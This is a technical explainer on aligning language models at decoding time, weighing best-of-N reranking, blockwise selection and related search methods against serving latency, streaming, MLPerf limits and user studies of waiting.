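# Latency, streaming and serving limits on aligning language models at decoding time

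## How does a server generate a reply, and where can alignment enter?

Decode-time alignment, also called inference-time or test-time alignment, steers a language model's replies towards stated preferences as the model generates them, without changing its weights. The usual alternative is to train the preferences into the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the model against a score that stands in for human judgement. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains it on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate scoring model.

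Developers often align a model during decoding because its weights are frozen or inaccessible, a reason given in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025). They also do it because preferences vary. A trained model's preferences come from its training data and, as *REAR* (2026) notes, can fit badly when a task calls for personal or diverse preferences. A method that acts during decoding can take a new preference with each request. For example, the method in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks candidate replies using a profile of the user. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined several rewards at generation time with no further training, though they concede that retrained models are efficient to run. Decode-time alignment moves the work from one training run to every request, where it happens while the user waits for a reply.

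### One request, from prompt to stream

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The fiftieth token depends on the forty-ninth, so no amount of hardware lets an ordinary server compute them side by side. (Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass, partly gets round this.)

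*Inside vLLM* (Gordic) traces a request through vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. The front end splits the prompt into tokens and passes them to the engine, where the request joins a waiting queue. At each engine step, a scheduler picks the requests to run, the model makes one forward pass over them (one trip through all its layers), and a sampler draws the next token for each. The engine then checks whether any reply has ended, which happens when the model produces its end marker or a stop phrase, or when the reply reaches a length limit.

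A server generates a reply in two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel, in one or more passes, and the server samples the first token of the reply. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one per step. Prefill keeps a GPU's arithmetic units busy, whereas memory traffic limits the speed of decode, because the GPU has to fetch all the model's weights from memory at each step to process just one token per request. In *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2024) ran Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on one A100 GPU. They found that the linear layers, which take up most of the running time, took nearly as long to process one decoded token as 128 prompt tokens. This difference in time per token between prefill and decode affects the running time of every alignment method.

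Each new token must also attend to the earlier ones, which requires two vectors per earlier token in each layer, a key and a value. The server keeps these vectors in GPU memory, in a KV cache that grows with every token, instead of recomputing them at every step. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced vLLM, that a token's cache entry depends on everything before it. Several candidate replies to one prompt can therefore share the prompt's part of the cache, but each needs its own entries once their texts diverge, and the size of those separate entries limits how many candidates a server can hold at once.

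Servers batch requests because each decode step has to fetch the model's weights anyway, so serving more requests in the same step adds little time until the arithmetic units fill up. Older systems batched whole requests, so a new request had to wait for the whole current batch to finish. The Orca system introduced batching at the level of single steps, now usually called continuous batching. After each step, finished requests leave and waiting ones enter if there is memory for their caches. Every ongoing reply still freezes if the engine stops to read a long new prompt, and Agrawal and colleagues recorded freezes of several seconds in the vLLM of the time. To avoid this, they split long prompts into chunks and processed each chunk alongside the ongoing decodes. Current vLLM also splits long prompts. An alignment method that generates sixteen candidates puts nearly as much load on the server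 as sixteen requests.

Streaming is the last stage. The server sends tokens to the user as it produces them instead of holding the reply until it is complete, so the user can start reading while the model is still generating it.

### Measuring the wait

Time to first token (TTFT) is the wait from sending a request to receiving the first piece of the reply. In *SARA* (2026) it is the sum of the time in the queue and the time for prefill, which explains why it can lengthen on a busy server even when the prompt is short. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between tokens after the first. End-to-end latency is the time until the last token arrives, and the three obey a simple identity:

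total time = TTFT + (tokens − 1) × TPOT

Modular's *Key metrics for LLM inference* gives an example of a 220-token reply with a TTFT of 80 milliseconds and a TPOT of 9.68 milliseconds. The full reply takes 80 + 219 × 9.68, or about 2,200 milliseconds. With streaming, the user sees the first word after about 80 milliseconds. If the server has to hold the text back until the reply is complete, the user waits 2.2 seconds, more than 27 times as long, even though the model does no extra computation.

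TPOT is an average, so it can obscure pauses. A stream that halts for half a second after every 50 tokens has a TPOT only 10 milliseconds higher than one that never halts, but a reader would notice the pauses. Engineers therefore also track inter-token latency, the gap between one token and the next.

Operators tend to set limits on the slowest requests as well as on the average. For example, one interactive test from MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, allows a 99th-percentile time to first token (TTFT) of two seconds, meaning that 99 per cent of requests must receive their first token within that time. Such a limit is hard to meet for methods whose running time varies from prompt to prompt. A search that usually finishes quickly but runs long on two prompts in a hundred can exceed the limit even if its average is excellent.

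Throughput is the number of tokens or requests the machine completes per second across all users. Larger batches raise throughput and lower the cost of each reply, but past a certain size they lengthen every step, so each user's text arrives more slowly. Goodput counts only the work that meets the latency limits, so it is a fairer measure than throughput for an interactive service.

### What the steering aims at

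Almost every method here relies on a reward model, which scores how well a reply to a prompt meets some preference. Developers usually train it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, in which people have marked the better one. Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become likely. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that reply A beats reply B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Mudgal and colleagues built their reward model by fine-tuning a small PaLM 2 model on public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. The reward can also come from something other than human preferences. In another experiment, they rewarded long replies.

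A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and text that scores extremely well can be bad text. So the aim is to raise the reward without straying far from the base model, the unmodified model that generates the candidates. The standard way of writing this is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The solution is a formula that *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives in a few lines:

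p(y | x) = π(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete reply, and π(y | x) is the probability the base model gives that reply. The reply's reward is r(x, y), and p(y | x) is its target probability after alignment. A smaller positive β gives the reward more influence and lets p move further from the base model. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Some papers multiply the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so a large β means strong steering. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

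Suppose only two replies are possible: a curt one with reward 0, which the base model writes 90 per cent of the time, and a helpful one with reward 2, which it writes 10 per cent of the time. At β = 1 the weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the probability of the helpful reply rises to 45 per cent. At β = 0.5 it rises to 86 per cent. A reply that the base model would never write keeps a probability of zero under any β, so this kind of steering can only produce replies that the base model already has some chance of writing.

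Z(x) is trivial to compute when there are only two possible replies, but in practice it has a term for every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of exactly 100 tokens. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) gives this intractable sum as the reason nobody can sample from the target directly. Comparing two finished replies is easy, because Z(x) cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. But a server writes a reply from left to right, and to choose each token correctly it would have to multiply each candidate's base probability by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might finish the reply from there. Every practical method approximates or avoids that average.

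### Where the methods enter, and when text can leave

Reranking happens at the end of the request. In its basic form, best-of-N, the server generates N complete replies, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In the experiments in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025), vLLM processes N copies of the prompt as a single batch, and scoring starts only when all the candidates are complete. Best-of-N is closely related to the target distribution, but it always picks the top-scoring reply instead of sampling. A variant called soft best-of-N picks the reply at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the reward. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) treats this variant as an approximation of the target distribution.

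Token-level guidance enters in every decode step, after the forward pass produces the logits and before the sampler draws a token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a general rule in which the server computes a reward for the text so far with each candidate token appended, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the result to that token's log-probability. Serving engines already have a hook at this point, which vLLM uses to set the logits of all forbidden tokens to minus infinity when a developer requires output in a fixed grammar. Applying a grammar takes little compute because it is a table of rules, but a reward signal usually requires running a second model.

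Scoring a reply that has barely begun is also difficult, because an ordinary reward model has learned from complete replies. Mudgal and colleagues instead train a value function, or prefix scorer, to predict the reward an unfinished reply will get if the base model completes it. Guiding decoding by this expected reward exactly solves a token-by-token version of the objective, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the whole-reply version behind RLHF.

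Search enters between stretches of decoding. The server extends one or more unfinished replies by some tokens, pauses to score the results, and continues from the highest-scoring ones. Blockwise selection, the simplest case, keeps one candidate after each short block, while tree search keeps several. Where a method enters also affects who can use it. Someone using a model through an API that returns only text can rerank its replies, but guiding tokens requires access to the logits, and search requires at least a way to make the model continue a partial reply.

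For a streaming product, the most important property of a decoding method is its commit point, the moment after which a piece of text can no longer change and the server can show it. Ordinary decoding and token-level guidance both commit each token as it is sampled, though guidance may be slower. Best-of-N commits nothing until every candidate is complete and scored, because any of them could still win. Mudgal and colleagues contrast this with blockwise selection, which can release text after decoding only one block, and they expect that users would find the wait for a long essay under best-of-N intolerable. A tree search can safely release a word once every surviving branch contains it.

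The commit point also affects what TTFT means. *LLM-Emu* (2026) defines it as the time until the server generates the first token, while Gordic defines it as the time until the first token is received. In ordinary streaming the two differ by little more than the network delay. Under best-of-N, a server may generate its first token in a tenth of a second but show nothing for many seconds, so the server-side definition would make the service look fast. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled*, had the same problem with models that write long hidden reasoning before they answer, and measured the time to first visible token instead. That is also the right measure for decode-time alignment, where the first visible token can never arrive before the first commit point.

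## How long does best-of-N delay the first word?

Best-of-N shows nothing until it has scored every candidate, so its first word usually arrives later than the last word of an ordinary reply. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long users will look at an empty screen. Industry benchmarks roughly indicate what operators aim for, and several recent studies have measured how people react to the wait.

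### Latency limits in MLPerf

MLPerf Inference is a set of tests in which chip makers and cloud companies run the same models on their own machines and publish the speeds. The version 6.0 results came out on 1 April 2026 (Kanter, 2026, *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*). One new test in that version has GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, summarise medical articles. The prompts average 5,000 tokens and the replies 1,250.

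MLCommons set limits for a strict "interactive" scenario and a looser "server" scenario. The two-second limit on 99th-percentile TTFT applies to the interactive scenario, which also limits TPOT to 15 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens a second. The server scenario limits TTFT to 3.0 seconds and TPOT to 80 milliseconds. The table adds the limits for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the limits NVIDIA lists for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in an earlier round. NVIDIA gives the Llama speed limits as 33 and 10 tokens a second per user, which the table converts to milliseconds.

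| Model | Scenario | TTFT limit | TPOT limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Interactive | 2.0 s | 15 ms |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Server | 3.0 s | 80 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2.0 s | 80 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Interactive | 0.5 s | 30 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Server | 2.0 s | 100 ms |

These benchmark rules determine which results count, but a commercial service can be faster or slower. When MLCommons announced the GPT-OSS limits, it cited no research on what users tolerate.

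A later round, v6.1, came out on 16 September 2026, according to the Russian trade report *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (electrikman.ru, 2026). The report also says MLCommons now allows speculative decoding, which can shorten TPOT, in some of the interactive tests. Neither that report nor Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* mentions a change to the GPT-OSS limits, though such press coverage could easily omit one.

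### How people react to waiting

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, ran a controlled experiment on the wait for the first token. In the experiment, 240 crowdworkers in the United States used a chat window connected to GPT-4o for either three creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan, or three advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of changing career. The server held back the first token until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, with the same delay throughout for each participant, then streamed the reply at 25 tokens a second. The 9-second delay is just under the limit of about ten seconds after which older software guidelines expect users' attention to drift.

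The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts participants sent or how often they copied and pasted, but participants rated the fastest replies lowest. On a seven-point scale, they rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness at 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, while the 20-second group's rating did not differ significantly from either.

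About 27 per cent of participants reported a delay at 2 seconds, 66 per cent at 9 seconds and 82 per cent at 20 seconds. Of the 140 who noticed one, about 45 per cent said it made little or no difference, and 31 per cent took it as a sign that the model was thinking. Fourteen per cent suspected a technical fault and 7 per cent mentioned frustration, and both reactions became more common as the delay grew.

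These results suggest that a slow first word doesn't ruin a chatbot. But the researchers paid participants to finish the tasks, which gave them a reason to sit through the delays, and they faced no pressure from colleagues or deadlines. The ratings also rose only slightly, by about a third of a point at most.

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied people who could leave at any time. Much of their data comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and compare the answers. When a model's provider was congested, answers took longer for reasons unrelated to the question, so Chen and colleagues could separate the effects of waiting and content. Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the response time lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1 per cent.

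Most of that loss came from very long waits. In the fastest eight tenths of conversations, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, visitors asked a second question at nearly the same rate. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the rate was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest tenth. The loss began earlier in WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations in which the median reply took only 6 seconds. When Chen and colleagues ranked the replies by speed, the share of users who sent another message was 1.4 points lower in the second-fastest tenth than in the fastest. Both datasets measure the wait until the last word, and visitors to compar:IA could read the text as it arrived, so neither dataset isolates the effect of an empty screen.

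People are less patient in spoken conversation. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, had participants talk in virtual reality to nine characters that answered after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the experience worse, and participants found delays beyond 4 seconds harder to bear. A character that made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see" seemed quicker to respond. A loading icon with a sound made no significant difference. Best-of-N can use filler phrases too, because an assistant can produce one before it has chosen an answer, but they cover a few seconds at most.

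On this evidence, ten seconds of silence would be a serious fault in a voice assistant, but people would probably put up with the same wait in a text tool they use for work.

### The delay formula

Best-of-N adds two terms to the ordinary wait for the first token, the time to decode the longest candidate and the time to score them all:

first visible word = prefill + longest length × TPOT + scoring

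Prefill here includes any time in the queue, and the length is in tokens.

With streaming, a server that just meets the interactive limits for GPT-OSS shows the first word within 2 seconds. If the server holds back a 500-token reply until it is complete, the user waits 2 + 500 × 0.015 = 9.5 seconds, excluding the time for scoring.

That figure assumes that every candidate has 500 tokens. In practice, the 16 replies differ in length, and the server has to wait for the longest. If the lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 150, the longest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 765 tokens. The wait is then 2 + 765 × 0.015, or about 13.5 seconds.

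For other numbers of candidates, the average longest length is μ + c × σ, where μ is the mean length, σ is the standard deviation and c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of c grows slowly with N:

| Candidates | c | Longest (tokens) | First word, interactive | First word, server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, streamed | – | – | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 1, held back | 0 | 500 | 9.5 s | 43 s |
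| 2 | 0.56 | 585 | 10.8 s | 50 s |
| 4 | 1.03 | 654 | 11.8 s | 55 s |
| 16 | 1.77 | 765 | 13.5 s | 64 s |
| 64 | 2.34 | 852 | 14.8 s | 71 s |
| 128 | 2.59 | 889 | 15.3 s | 74 s |

The average reply in the GPT-OSS test is much longer than 500 tokens. At 1,250 tokens, the first word would appear after about 21 seconds at the interactive speed and 103 seconds at the server speed, even if all the candidates were equally long.

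These numbers rest on several assumptions, the first being that scoring takes no time. A reward model processes all the tokens of a finished reply in parallel, as a language model does with a prompt, so scoring is usually quick compared with hundreds of decode steps. A large reward model or a long prompt would add to the wait.

The calculation also assumes TPOT is the same for 16 candidates as for one. This holds only if the machine has spare capacity, because on a busy machine the extra candidates slow every step.

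The normal distribution is also a simplifying assumption. The relevant standard deviation is among replies to a single prompt, which will be close to zero for a question with a one-word answer and large for a request like "tell me about Rome". Lengths may also be skewed, with a few very long replies. With a lognormal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation, the longest of 16 replies would be about 815 tokens and the wait would be 14.2 seconds, so the shape matters less than the spread. An operator can limit the wait by capping reply length. A cap of 600 tokens would keep the first word within 11 seconds, but it would cut off about a quarter of the candidates in the normal example.

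The averages understate the problem for an operator who has to meet a 99th-percentile limit on TTFT. In one request in a hundred, the longest of 16 candidates exceeds about 984 tokens, and the wait is longer than 16.8 seconds. With streaming, the length of a reply doesn't affect its own TTFT.

The formula also gives the longest reply that fits the time limit. If prefill takes 0.5 seconds and scoring takes 0.1, a two-second limit leaves 1.4 seconds for decoding. At 15 milliseconds per token, that is enough for 93 tokens, or a short paragraph. This is one reason to choose between short blocks of text instead of whole replies. To decode a 765-token candidate in the same 1.4 seconds, the server would need a TPOT of about 1.8 milliseconds, or nearly 550 tokens a second for every candidate.

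How bad the delay is for users depends heavily on the server's speed. The 9.5 seconds in the simplest example is close to the middle delay that Tan and colleagues tested, and 13.5 seconds falls between their middle and longest delays. A fast text service could perhaps offer best-of-16 for replies of this length without annoying many people, although the delay would far exceed the MLPerf limit. At the server speed, the user waits over a minute, three times the longest delay Tan and colleagues tested.

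### Do parallel candidates remove the delay?

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, describe the wall-clock time of best-of-N as "largely unaffected by N", because a server can generate and evaluate the candidates in parallel.

The arithmetic supports Sun and colleagues on the time to finish a reply. Going from 16 candidates to 128 multiplies the decoding work by about eight but adds less than 2 seconds to the wait. They acknowledge that the server needs several GPUs once the candidates outnumber the largest batch that fits on one. They put practical values of N between 4 and 128. Matching the best trained models may take between 1,000 and 60,000 candidates, which they consider out of reach because it would tie up dozens or even hundreds of GPUs.

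A server that generates one candidate can stream it, so the user starts reading after 2 seconds. With two candidates, the server has to hold both back until it can choose one, and the first word appears after 10.8 seconds. Most of the delay therefore comes with the second candidate. Extra GPUs can run more candidates side by side, but they don't remove this delay, because each candidate still takes several hundred steps that have to happen in order. Stopping weak candidates early saves work and may avoid the wait for an unusually long one, but the server still has to finish the winning candidate before showing it.

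Hardware that speeds up every step would shorten the wait, but best-of-N would still take longer than streaming to show its first word, because most of the wait would be spent on decoding that a streamed reply doesn't need before it starts.

The right measure, completion time or first-word time, depends on who receives the reply. A program that extracts data from it needs the whole text, and so does someone who will open a drafted email later. For them, reranking raises the wait from 9.5 seconds to 13.5, an increase of 42 per cent. For a person reading along, it raises the wait from 2 seconds to 13.5. At four words a second, that person would have read about 45 words of a streamed reply before the reranked one appeared.

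According to MLCommons, the older MLPerf test with GPT-J timed only the last token, whereas the Llama 3.1 8B test measures time to first token (TTFT) and time per output token (TPOT) separately. With enough spare hardware, a best-of-16 server would have looked moderately slow under the GPT-J rule, but it fails the newer limits if TTFT means the time until the user sees the first token.

### Showing the winner

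Once best-of-N has chosen a winner, the server has the whole reply and can show it all at once. Another part of Chen and colleagues' research suggests that showing it all at once has its own drawback.

From March 2026, compar:IA stored earlier answers to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site either streamed a fresh answer or replayed a stored one from the same model, at random. The developers meant the replay to look like streaming, but a software bug cut its pauses short. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer to the same set of prompts.

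Visitors disliked the replays, which lowered the chance of winning a decisive vote (one that was not a tie) by 25.8 percentage points among answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57 per cent of those votes when streamed and 29 per cent when replayed, and voters more often called the replayed versions superficial or incorrect. The estimated penalty was 48 points for answers of more than 1,500 characters (a typical 500-token reply in English is longer than that), but a test for a steady trend with length was inconclusive.

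The comparison with best-of-N is imperfect, because a replayed answer appeared early, usually beside another answer that was still growing, whereas a best-of-N reply appears late and all at once. The contrast with the growing answer explains only part of the effect, since even when both answers were replays, each received fewer thumbs-up than a fresh answer would have. Chen and colleagues do not establish how a delay before the first word combines with the way the text then unfolds. A reader who has waited 13 seconds might take the delay as a sign of effort, as some participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment did, or might be more annoyed.

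An operator could release the winning reply gradually to imitate streaming. At 25 tokens a second, a 500-token reply would take another 20 seconds, so the last word would arrive after about 33.5 seconds instead of 13.5. Chen and colleagues recommend testing gradual release at a readable pace, but they found no sign that visitors reward extra time once an answer is streaming. A slow display could therefore improve the first impression but make fast readers wait again.

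### The best_of option in OpenAI's API and vLLM

OpenAI built a form of best-of-N into its text-completion interface. On the interface's reference page, *Create completion*, a parameter called best_of sets how many completions the server generates, up to 20, before it returns the best one. OpenAI states in the parameter's entry that "Results cannot be streamed." It places no such restriction on a second parameter, n, which makes the server return several completions without discarding any, so the obstacle to streaming is the need to choose among completions.

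With this option, OpenAI's server picks the completion whose tokens have the highest average log probability under the model. A completion whose tokens all had a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.11, and one whose tokens all had a probability of 0.5 scores about −0.69. A high score means that the text was predictable for the model, so picking by this score does not align the model with anyone's preferences. A dull or harmful reply can score well, whereas a reward model could give it a low score.

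The example is still useful because this kind of scoring takes almost no time. The server computes the probabilities as it decodes, so it doesn't have to run a second model at the end. But it must hold back the text, because later tokens can raise or lower an unfinished completion's average. A faster reward model would therefore shorten only the last term of the delay formula, and the much larger decoding term would stay the same.

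The serving engine vLLM also had a best_of option. Its developers removed it when they rewrote the engine as V1, "due to limited usage", and say they would consider restoring removed features only if there were strong demand. They do not mention delay or streaming as a reason. Low usage is also weak evidence about how often people rerank replies, since developers can generate several candidates with vLLM and rank them in separate code with any reward model.

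## Can a reply be chosen and shown block by block?

Blockwise selection shortens the wait for the first word by choosing among short blocks instead of whole replies. Mudgal and colleagues describe a procedure with two settings, the number of candidates K and the block length M:

1. The base model generates K continuations of M tokens each, independently of one another.
2. The value function reads the prompt, the reply so far and each continuation, and predicts the reward of the finished reply.
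3. The server keeps the continuation with the highest prediction and discards the others.
4. The server can now show that block. It starts again from the end of the block and stops when a winning block contains the end marker.

The first visible word now has to wait for only one block:

first visible word = prefill + M × TPOT + scoring

With 2 seconds of prefill and 15 milliseconds per token, the first 32-token block appears after about 2.5 seconds, plus scoring time. Best-of-16 took 13.5 seconds at the same speed, for replies averaging 500 tokens. The wait is also more predictable, because no candidate in a block can run longer than M tokens.

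### Does it need fewer candidates?

Mudgal and colleagues report that blockwise selection can reach the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. They base this on an experiment with Reddit conversations in which the reward was the length of the reply. The base model was PaLM 2-XXS, and they fine-tuned the value function from the same model. With 6 candidates per block, the replies were about as long as those from best-of-50, at about the same divergence from the base model.

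Blockwise selection saves generation by choosing after each block rather than once per reply. For a three-block reply, best-of-50 generates 150 blocks and picks one of 50 complete replies. Blockwise selection with K = 6 generates 18 blocks and keeps the best of six at each step. If the blocks were independent, only about one in 216 ordinary replies would do as well in all three positions.

Blockwise selection works only if the value function ranks blocks accurately, which is easy when the reward is length. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness instead, it improved substantially on the base model but fell short of best-of-N, as it did at summarising Reddit posts. When they applied the same helpfulness and harmlessness value function to a different base model, PaLM 2-XS, the two methods were on par. The shortfall is therefore not universal, but these results don't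 support treating the tenfold figure as a general saving.

One likely cause is that the value functions are weaker scorers than the reward model. On 1,500 test pairs of complete replies, where guessing would match people's choices 50 per cent of the time, the reward model matched them 71 per cent of the time and the value functions 63 per cent.

Mudgal and colleagues trained value functions in two ways. The simpler method, FUDGE, takes a finished reply with a reward of, for example, 3 and trains the value function to predict 3 at every point in it. These targets are noisy because the same opening can lead to good and bad endings. The other method, CD-Q, trains the prediction at each point to match the average prediction one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the real reward only at the end. In the length experiment, FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than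 CD-Q's, and only CD-Q matched best-of-N when choosing blocks.

Starting from a better model also reduces the number of candidates needed. With a model already trained with DPO, 8 candidates per block did about as well as 32 with the model without DPO, at a similar total divergence. An operator could therefore train the common preferences into the model and use blockwise selection for the rest.

### What each block boundary costs

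Mudgal and colleagues say that blockwise selection has similar throughput to best-of-N for the same K. The two methods do generate a similar number of tokens, but with blockwise selection the server also has to stop after every block to score the candidates and restart from the winner.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, measured the effect on one A100 GPU. Their method handles several goals at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. At each block, it reweights the goals to favour whichever is doing worst, then picks the candidate block with the highest weighted score. They used the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 2B, with 16 candidates and 16-token blocks, and also timed ordinary blockwise selection. The last two columns of the table apply their speeds to a 256-token reply.

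| Method | Seconds per 100 tokens | First text shown | Reply complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, streamed | 0.32 | almost at once | 0.8 s |
| Best-of-16 | 1.0 | 2.6 s | 2.6 s |
| Blockwise selection | 3.14 | 0.5 s | 8.0 s |
| Robust version | 3.28 | 0.5 s | 8.4 s |

Blockwise selection showed its first text about two seconds earlier than best-of-16 but finished more than five seconds later. That delay comes to about 0.34 seconds per block. Some of it probably depends on the software, since a server that keeps the winning candidate's KV cache has less to recompute than one that processes the text again. Longer blocks also spread the delay over more tokens. Still, blockwise selection is a poor choice for a client that needs only the finished reply.

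Shorter blocks improved the text when Son and colleagues compared blocks of 16, 64 and 256 tokens on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Replies had at most 256 tokens, so the longest block was a whole reply. They took the lower of each reply's helpfulness and harmlessness scores and compared it with the lower score of an ordinary reply. Their method won more often as the blocks became shorter. On UltraFeedback, a broader collection of prompts, they tried blocks of 4 to 128 tokens, and 16 and 32 worked best. They suggest that the value function has trouble predicting how very short blocks will affect the final reward.

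They also trained a copy of the model on 16,000 replies that their method had produced. The copy generates one reply at ordinary speed. With GPT-4o as the judge, it beat the original model on the weaker of the two goals 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.1 per cent for the full method. If the preferences are fixed, an operator can keep most of the gain without running the full method on every request.

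### Cutting the text at natural breaks

Fixed blocks can end mid-phrase, which makes them awkward to score. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's uncertainty to choose where each segment ends. Its method, CARDS, measures the entropy of the next token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options. This is based on other researchers' earlier observation that models are usually confident within a unit of meaning and less certain about the first token of the next. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, CARDS ended a segment when the entropy reached 3.0, equivalent to an even choice among about 20 tokens. It also ended any segment that grew too long, for example at 32 tokens.

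CARDS draws one segment at a time and uses an ordinary reward model to score the reply so far. If the score reaches a threshold, it keeps the segment. If the score falls short by d, it keeps the segment with probability exp(−d/0.7), which is 37 per cent for a shortfall of 0.7 and 6 per cent for a shortfall of 2. Otherwise it discards the segment and draws another. The threshold starts halfway between the prompt's score and the final target score, and rises as the reply grows.

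For replies of up to 128 tokens, CARDS took 75.8 minutes per 100 replies with Llama, against 234.7 minutes for best-of-20. With Mistral-7B, the times were 48.4 and 236.7 minutes. CARDS therefore cut the total time by roughly 70 to 80 per cent, but the effect on latency depends on how the baseline ran. Best-of-20 needed 2,580 model calls and 141 seconds per reply, or 55 milliseconds per call. CARDS took almost the same time per call, which suggests that both methods processed their candidates one after another. A server that generated all 20 replies in parallel would need only 128 steps, or about 7 seconds at that pace, compared with 45 seconds per reply for CARDS with Llama and 29 with Mistral.

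CARDS saves a lot of computation. With Llama, it generated about 6.5 tokens for every token it kept, whereas best-of-20 generates 20. But it can be slower than parallel best-of-N on a machine with spare capacity.

Redrawing also makes the wait for the first word unpredictable. Suppose each draw of a 20-token segment takes 0.3 seconds and one draw in five succeeds. The average wait for the first segment is 1.5 seconds, but about one request in a hundred needs more than 20 draws, or over 6 seconds. An operator with a 99th-percentile latency limit would do better to draw several candidates in parallel, or to cap the number of draws and accept the best candidate so far.

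Batching is also harder because segments in different replies end at different times. Li and colleagues tried a simple version that cut every reply in a batch at the same point, based on the average entropy. Increasing the batch from one reply to four raised the number of language-model calls per reply from 568 to 927 and lowered the reward score from 12.17 to 9.74. They propose continuous batching as a remedy.

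### How much effort should go into the opening?

The methods so far treat every block alike. Quamar and colleagues propose an adaptive search that generates more candidates for the early blocks. For a 128-token reply in four blocks, one schedule uses 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates, which totals 3,840 generated tokens, the same as best-of-30.

The idea is that the opening largely determines the direction of the reply. In the paper's example, a user asks for a pep talk for a teenager who feels worthless and wants to leave school. One possible opening praises the teenager for speaking up and has a reward of 0.92, while another advises giving up on school and has a reward of 0.05. Sampling more candidates for the first block makes it more likely that the good opening is among them, which matters because later blocks cannot repair a bad opening that the user has already seen.

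They tested eight models on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, with GPT-4.1 comparing each reply with one from the same model without any search. Averaged over the models, the win rates were:

| Schedule | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Best-of-30, whole replies | 70.5% |
| More candidates for late blocks | 72.5% |
| Equal candidates for all blocks | 75.4% |
| More candidates for early blocks | 76.9% |

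Most of the improvement over best-of-30 comes simply from choosing block by block. Shifting effort to the opening adds only 1.6 points over spreading it equally, a modest difference with 300 prompts per model. The gap between early and late effort is larger, at 4.4 points, so the evidence is clearer that an operator shouldn't reduce effort on the opening.

For an interactive product, though, extra work is most disruptive in the first block, because the user sees nothing until that block is finished. The schedule above does 53 per cent of its work there. If the machine has room for 64 candidates at full speed, the first block still takes 32 steps, or about half a second at 15 milliseconds each. If it has room for only 32, the block takes about twice as long. The later blocks, which need far fewer candidates, arrive when the user already has something to read.

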